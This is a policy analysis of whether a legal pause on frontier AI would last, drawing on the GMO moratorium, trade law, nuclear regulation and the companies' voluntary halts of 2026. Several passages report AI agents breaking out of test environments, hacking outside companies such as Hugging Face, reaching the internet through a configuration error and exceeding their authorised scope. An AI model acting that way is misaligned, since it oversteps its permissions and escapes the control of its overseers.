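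A pause that China joined would remove that problem, but if both countries kept adding chips, each would have less time every year to discover a secret advance by the other and respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a proposal in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 at the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Both would keep building and buying chips in the meantime. If a secret project would need twelve months to pass the agreed limit at the start, and the computing power available to it doubled every year, it would need six months after one year, three months after two years, and about six weeks after three. Even if neither side cheated or moved further ahead, a government that trusted the agreement at first could come to see it as a danger by the third or fourth year.

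Better methods would shorten that time further. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, so a pause of more than a few months would also have to restrict research. Governments might have little time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building. Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving an agreement, partly because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. With a longer notice period, a country outside the agreement could build what it needed while members were still bound by it.

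Leicht thinks a single country outside the agreement would defeat it, because investors and researchers would move there and its government would have good reason to welcome them. He adds that moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the data-centre bill within hours, and that moderates called it "China First". The bill restricts chip exports to stop other countries from getting ahead. Leicht considers this inadequate because supply chains can move, but they may move more slowly than he assumes. According to Barnett, a small number of factories make almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

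Some theorists dispute the premise that each country gains by racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest, whatever its rivals want. The result follows most naturally if leaders expect to lose control of what they build, since winning the race would then be worth little. European governments had no such reason to hold back on GM maize, because they did not fear that another country's crops would endanger Europe. The argument is sound, but it applies only to leaders who already accept the danger. Rivalry would be most likely to end a pause if those leaders lost office, or if some years without a disaster made them doubt the danger.

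### Tariffs and trade law

In the GMO dispute, exporting countries challenged a moratorium that kept their products out of a large market. An AI pause would resemble that moratorium only if it barred foreign systems. No other government would have an obvious trade complaint if the United States stopped its own companies from training larger models, but if the EU refused to admit new American models, the United States would have much the same complaint it had about maize.

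The United States has already threatened Europe over its rules for technology companies. In August 2025 Trump said that countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory would face substantial new tariffs and limits on their access to American chips. That December, his trade representative's office named European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in the American market. The threats were over existing online platform laws and digital services taxes, which cost American companies far less than a closed market for new AI models would.

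These threats are harder to resist than the American case at the WTO, where any retaliation was capped and years away. A president who imposes tariffs on his own authority does not have to wait for a ruling or keep to a cap, though American courts may limit him. In a dispute over AI, European governments could face tariffs on cars and medicines within weeks.

Trade law would probably have less effect on AI than it had on GMOs. The SPS Agreement covers risks from food, pests and diseases, so its rules on risk assessment and undue delay do not apply to a language model, though two other WTO agreements might apply.

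The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers rules for goods. Article 2.2 bars governments from restricting trade more than necessary to meet a legitimate aim, such as national security or human safety. Article 5.2 requires governments to check whether a product meets the rules "as expeditiously as possible", which is close to the standard that the EU broke on GMOs. The agreement could apply to a robot or a medical device that contains AI, but it is unlikely to apply to a model that people use over the internet, because that is a service.

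Services come under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), where a country's duties depend largely on which sectors it has promised to open. The EU and the United States both made promises on computer services in the 1990s, but no WTO panel has decided whether a general-purpose AI model counts as a computer service. If it does, Article XVI forbids a government to limit the number of foreign suppliers in that sector. A total ban can count as a limit of zero, as the WTO's appeal judges ruled in 2005 when Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against online gambling. Under Article VI, where a foreign supplier needs permission, the authorities must tell it their decision within a reasonable period. An unofficial freeze that left applications unanswered for years could be challenged under that rule for much the same reason the European moratorium was.

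A declared pause would be easier to defend, because the GATS lets governments take measures necessary to protect human life or public order, provided the measures are not disguised protectionism. It does not require the kind of risk assessment that the national GMO bans lacked. A government would still have to show that the measure was necessary, and a rule that stopped foreign models while a domestic company kept training its own would very likely fail. A pause that applied equally to all developers would have a good chance of surviving.

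Losing a WTO case might not end a European pause. After Antigua won its case against US restrictions on online gambling, WTO arbitrators let it retaliate by only $21 million a year, and the United States kept most of the restrictions. The WTO's appeal body has also lacked a quorum since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments, so a government that loses can avoid a binding ruling by appealing. The EU and some other members have agreed on a substitute for appeals, but the United States has not joined it. Pressure on a European pause would therefore come mainly from American tariffs and limits on chip exports, with trade law as a supporting argument.

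Although trade pressure would end a pause that the United States opposed, American control of chips might help to hold together a pause that it led. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that requires data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain American licences for advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. The rule is meant to stop China from renting computing power abroad. If Washington wanted a pause, it could use the same kind of rule against countries that refused to join.

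### How governments have responded so far

The EU has already postponed part of its AI law under pressure from business. The AI Act of 2024 set strict duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the first of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. By July 2025 a group of European corporate leaders was asking for a delay amid a growing fear of being left behind, according to Olson's *Europe's AI Law Needs a Smart Pause, Not a Stop* (2025). *The Wrong Pause*, an opinion piece from Anticoruptie.md that is critical of the industry, says that more than 45 European companies joined the call, including Airbus and Mistral, and that technology companies spend €151 million a year lobbying in Brussels. The Commission ruled out a pause that July but proposed delays in November.

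The law that made the change entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The episode suggests that a favourable legal default may not be enough to protect a restraint. The American rider lapsed because its supporters had to pass legislation to keep it, but the EU duties would have applied on schedule unless their opponents passed a law, which they did in about eight months.

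Besides lobbying, late technical standards contributed to the delay. Companies would use these standards to show that they complied, so even supporters of the AI Act had a reason to wait. Legislators also kept the duties and added a ban on AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent. And the postponed rules govern how companies use AI, not how capable a model they may train. Still, the EU postponed duties that would have cost far less than a pause, and the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, sees a regulatory chill spreading there.

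The US government has refused to slow development at all. Two days after Amodei and other AI chiefs called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc (2026), *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster (2026), *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*), and said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood (2026), *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*). On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News and the Associated Press). In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI.

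*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes Trump's refusal to slow AI development mainly to rivalry with China. He held to that refusal even though the heads of the largest AI companies had asked for a slower pace and a poll cited by Townhall found that most of his voters would have accepted a halt. This is some evidence that competition between countries matters more to him than what companies or voters want. It is weaker evidence about how a pause would end, because a government that had agreed to one would presumably see the danger differently.

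Garekar also describes a divided Congress and thinks significant safety laws or global cooperation are unlikely before a major incident. A serious incident had already happened in July, when more than a thousand autonomous AI agents from OpenAI hacked outside companies. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for outside evaluators. The Townhall column praises it for avoiding a complete stall while China continues developing AI.

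## The case that an AI pause could withstand the pressure

Some opponents of a long AI pause fear that it would be too hard to end. A 2023 argument for this view begins with the history of earlier moratoria. Some ended quickly, such as the one scientists observed in 1974 on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. Others became lasting bans, as in Germany, where a nuclear moratorium after the 2011 Fukushima accident was meant to last three months but became part of a complete exit from nuclear power.

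On this argument, an AI pause would last, as Germany's reactor shutdowns did, because nobody could pass the test for lifting it. If governments required proof that a new system was safe, developers would have to show that it was not hiding its intentions, even under close inspection. They could not do that in six months, and perhaps not in decades. Chips would keep improving, so the longer the pause lasted, the further AI might jump when it ended, and fear of that jump would be another reason to extend it. People worried about their jobs would also support an extension. One critic estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance of legal restrictions, with no fixed end date, that delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

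The European moratorium is some evidence that an AI pause would not hold. Of the seven governments that demanded proof of no harm in 1999, three voted to approve Bt-11 maize in 2004 and only one, Austria, voted against it. But those governments had a scientific committee with an accepted way of assessing maize. Nobody has an accepted way of showing that an AI system more capable than people is safe, so a demand for proof might hold for longer in an AI pause.

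The same critic thought a long pause would need something close to a world government, because any country that broke it could become far richer than the rest. The argument therefore supports the idea that one country's voters and officials would keep a pause going, but does little to show that other countries would.

One reply to such fears is that ordinary regulation has held back individual industries for decades while the rest of the economy carried on. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply 55.8 per cent of US electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. Work began on the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina in 1978, and American companies completed no reactor started after it until 2023. Regulators never banned reactors, but they kept adding requirements until building one was no longer profitable. High interest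 rates and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt the industry.

Nuclear power is a helpful comparison because Americans could get their electricity from coal and gas instead, and few of them noticed that new reactors were not being built. GM crops are missing from most European fields for a similar reason. A pause that left existing AI running might go equally unnoticed. The comparison is weaker on rivalry, because a country that built more reactors than the United States did not gain a lasting lead over it, whereas a country that kept developing AI might. Countries could also cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it kept developing biological weapons after signing the treaty against them.

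### The companies' pauses of 2026

AI companies halted some of their own work several times in 2026, though no law required it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, its next flagship model, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. In response, it stopped for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI announced the halt on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

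The halt covered only the latest models meant for release. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems better and extend its monitoring, which now uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

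In September, OpenAI imposed a wider halt on both the training and the internal use of its most capable models. A model in training had exploited a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot over the internet. OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of its research systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, cut off internet access during training, and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

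OpenAI decided for itself when it was ready to resume training. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other vulnerabilities in a review earlier in the year but had not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI plans to restore internet access when better safeguards justify it, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company did not describe those safeguards.

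OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September, citing The Wall Street Journal. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back to meet its safety standards.

Anthropic's largest halt was not prompted by an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The delay lasts at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief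 could copy) and improve its alignment. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Anthropic now also waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help to develop more capable ones, and has put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it can detect misuse better. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the new one. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic's October stock-market prospectus disclosed one of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Investors did not treat the six-week delay as a disaster. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of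 the announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day.

These halts are better evidence about starting a pause than about keeping one. They show that a developer can stop expensive work without losing its customers, and can sometimes work out which specific repairs a vague danger calls for. But OpenAI's two training halts lasted less than four weeks in total, while the drilling ban faced its decisive test in its twenty-seventh year. Nobody had time to organise against the companies' halts. Nor did anyone need to, since each company could restart whenever it chose, whereas a government would have to keep others from restarting.

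The companies also did not believe they were demonstrating a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for a slower pace that the law would impose on everyone.

### How a pause would be enforced and lifted

Several proposals would turn a slowdown into law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced companion bills, separate from the data-centre bill, that would restrict AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) until a federal safety review is working. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Both bills are still in committee. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* describes these bills and Representative Yassamin Ansari's call for a permanent ban on superintelligence.

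The bills tie the end of the pause to creating a review institution, a task that can be finished, as the EU's labelling rules were. But a president who disliked the pause could set up the institution quickly and staff it with people who approved everything.

Amodei proposes a much shorter stop. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to the plan. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called this regulatory capture, meaning rules that established companies shape to their advantage (AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026)). If the agency did nothing during the waiting period, work would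 resume automatically.

OpenAI has suggested a condition for continuing that would be much harder to meet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI treats that as a distant aim because each new level of capability brings surprises. If Congress made a full safety case the legal condition for resuming, a pause could last as long as the critics of 2023 feared.

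The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a real halt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. The plan sets a condition for ending the pause, which most pause proposals lack, but it would also give American companies a reason to want the talks to fail.

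Most of these plans rely on controlling computing power for enforcement. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that AI can be stopped but that governments need to target the chips. MIRI proposes a detailed version of this idea, with monitored data centres and limits on training. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, California is considering blunter tools, including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the companies.

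### Where the two views part

People who expect a pause to last think voters would barely notice it and might even be pleased, while those who expect it to collapse think voters would feel its costs through falling investment, lost jobs or more expensive AI. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Sixty-seven per cent think AI is advancing too quickly, and 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly. Wiblin favours a slowdown, but so wide a gap is hard to explain by the wording of a question.

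Voters already see a cost of AI development in their electricity bills. About 45 local measures on data centres went before American voters in November 2026, and roughly 33 restrictive ones passed. Krueger reads the results as a demand for a pause on AI itself. Landes objects that people were voting about utility bills, noise and strained infrastructure. Even if Landes is right, a pause could bring some relief by slowing construction, whereas the drilling ban offered drivers no relief when gasoline prices rose.

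Pollsters could test how solid this support is by asking the same question before and after a fall in employment that people blamed on limits on AI, as Pew did on energy in February and June 2008. Asking whether people would accept a specific loss for these limits, such as a smaller pension, would be more informative than asking only about safety. Shocks can also increase support for restrictions. The Deepwater Horizon spill led to the closure of waters that the end of the drilling ban had opened, and Wiblin expects that another incident on the scale of the Hugging Face hack will be necessary before Congress can override a veto.

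The two sides also disagree about whether outsiders could challenge a pause in court. Foreign governments would probably have a weaker case under trade law than they had over GM crops, but companies could sue at home. American law lets a court order an agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed a decision, so a developer still waiting for an answer to its application could make an argument similar to the one that defeated the EU. That argument would be weaker if a law plainly forbade large training runs. The oil companies that won $1.1 billion over their California leases had contracts with the government, while AI developers generally have no contract that gives them permission to train.

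Companies that agree among themselves to slow down face a different risk, because antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, November 2026) addresses this risk. A statute that ordered the slowdown would largely remove it.

Lawsuits could also support restraint. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses Amodei's view that obeying an AI law should not shield a company from liability for harm. A developer that could be sued for what its next model did would have one more reason to accept a delay. The first court ruling on a refused licence, or on a Californian shutdown order if the state adopts that power, would be better evidence for or against these claims than any analysis in advance.

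The disagreement over whether AI work can move elsewhere partly concerns hardware. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a worldwide ban on chips raised the price elevenfold, progress at that rate would cancel the rise in about seven to ten years, and small teams could then train systems that only large companies can afford now. Defenders of a pause answer that this progress depends on investment that a pause would stop, and that skilled people and money would leave a field that could not expect to sell its next product.

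The voluntary pauses of 2026, which bound only some competitors, favour the pessimists. While OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic held off pretraining, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A pause under California law would be a better small-scale test, because a company could escape it by moving its training to another state while keeping its access to US investors and chips. If companies stayed, the fear that a national pause would drive them abroad would look exaggerated. If they left within months, a pause in one country would need very strong controls on chips.

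### One recession, three designs of pause

The remaining disagreement is about what happens if nobody acts, and here the form of the law matters most. Suppose Congress has required a federal licence for any training run above a set size. Without such a law, a spending rider could do little to stop training, because American companies need no agency's permission to train a model. Suppose also that a pause is in its second year when technology companies cut their spending on data centres, the country falls into recession, and voters blame the pause.

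The president now wants it ended. In Congress it still has 250 supporters in the House and 56 in the Senate, which are the numbers of seats that Wiblin gives the Democrats after the 2026 elections, at a minimum in the House. (Not all Democrats would support a pause, and some Republicans would, so the numbers are only an illustration.)

| Design | If nobody acts | Who can end it during the recession | Supporters in Congress who must change sides |
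|---|---|---|---|
| A yearly rider that forbids the agency to issue licences | It ends with the fiscal year | The president, by refusing to sign a spending law that contains it | None |
| A statute that forbids large training runs for five years | It lasts until its expiry date | The House, the Senate and the president together | 33 representatives and 16 senators |
| A regulator that approves no licences | It continues with no end date | The head of the agency, or a president who can replace that person | None |

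The president can threaten to veto a spending bill that contains the rider, as Bush did in 2008, and the supporters are 40 representatives and 11 senators short of the votes to override him. Their best hope is to refuse to fund the government until the president gives in. Wiblin regards spending laws as a promising way to pass AI rules because presidents find them hard to veto, but in 2008 Congress feared a shutdown more than Bush did. A shutdown would close the licensing agency, so no company would get a licence until it ended, but in a recession the supporters might not hold out for long.

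The five-year statute survives the same recession unless enough supporters desert it to give the president's allies the 218 votes in the House and 60 in the Senate needed to repeal it. The president could still decline to enforce it, as Donald Trump did when he repeatedly put off enforcing the 2024 law that required the sale or closure of TikTok's American business. But an AI developer might hesitate to rely on non-enforcement if a later administration could seek prison terms for violations. The statute's protection also ends with its term, so if the recession came in the fifth year, supporters would need a new law and would be as exposed as they were under the rider.

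If a regulator maintains the pause by withholding approvals, the outcome depends on who runs the agency. A determined head could leave every application unanswered for years, and opponents of the pause might never get a vote they could win. A developer could sue over the delay, but a court would normally order the agency to decide without telling it to approve. A new head could approve the first application within weeks, and Congress could stop that only by passing a law that the president would veto. The European moratorium was harder to reverse because no single person could dismiss the governments that opposed approvals.

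Anyone can judge most of this before a recession by reading the bill, which sets what happens on the expiry date and who must sign any change. It is harder to know whether a president would enforce the law or an agency would keep refusing licences. The best evidence would be how the same officials treated a smaller AI rule that had become expensive, such as a refusal to let one company release a finished model.
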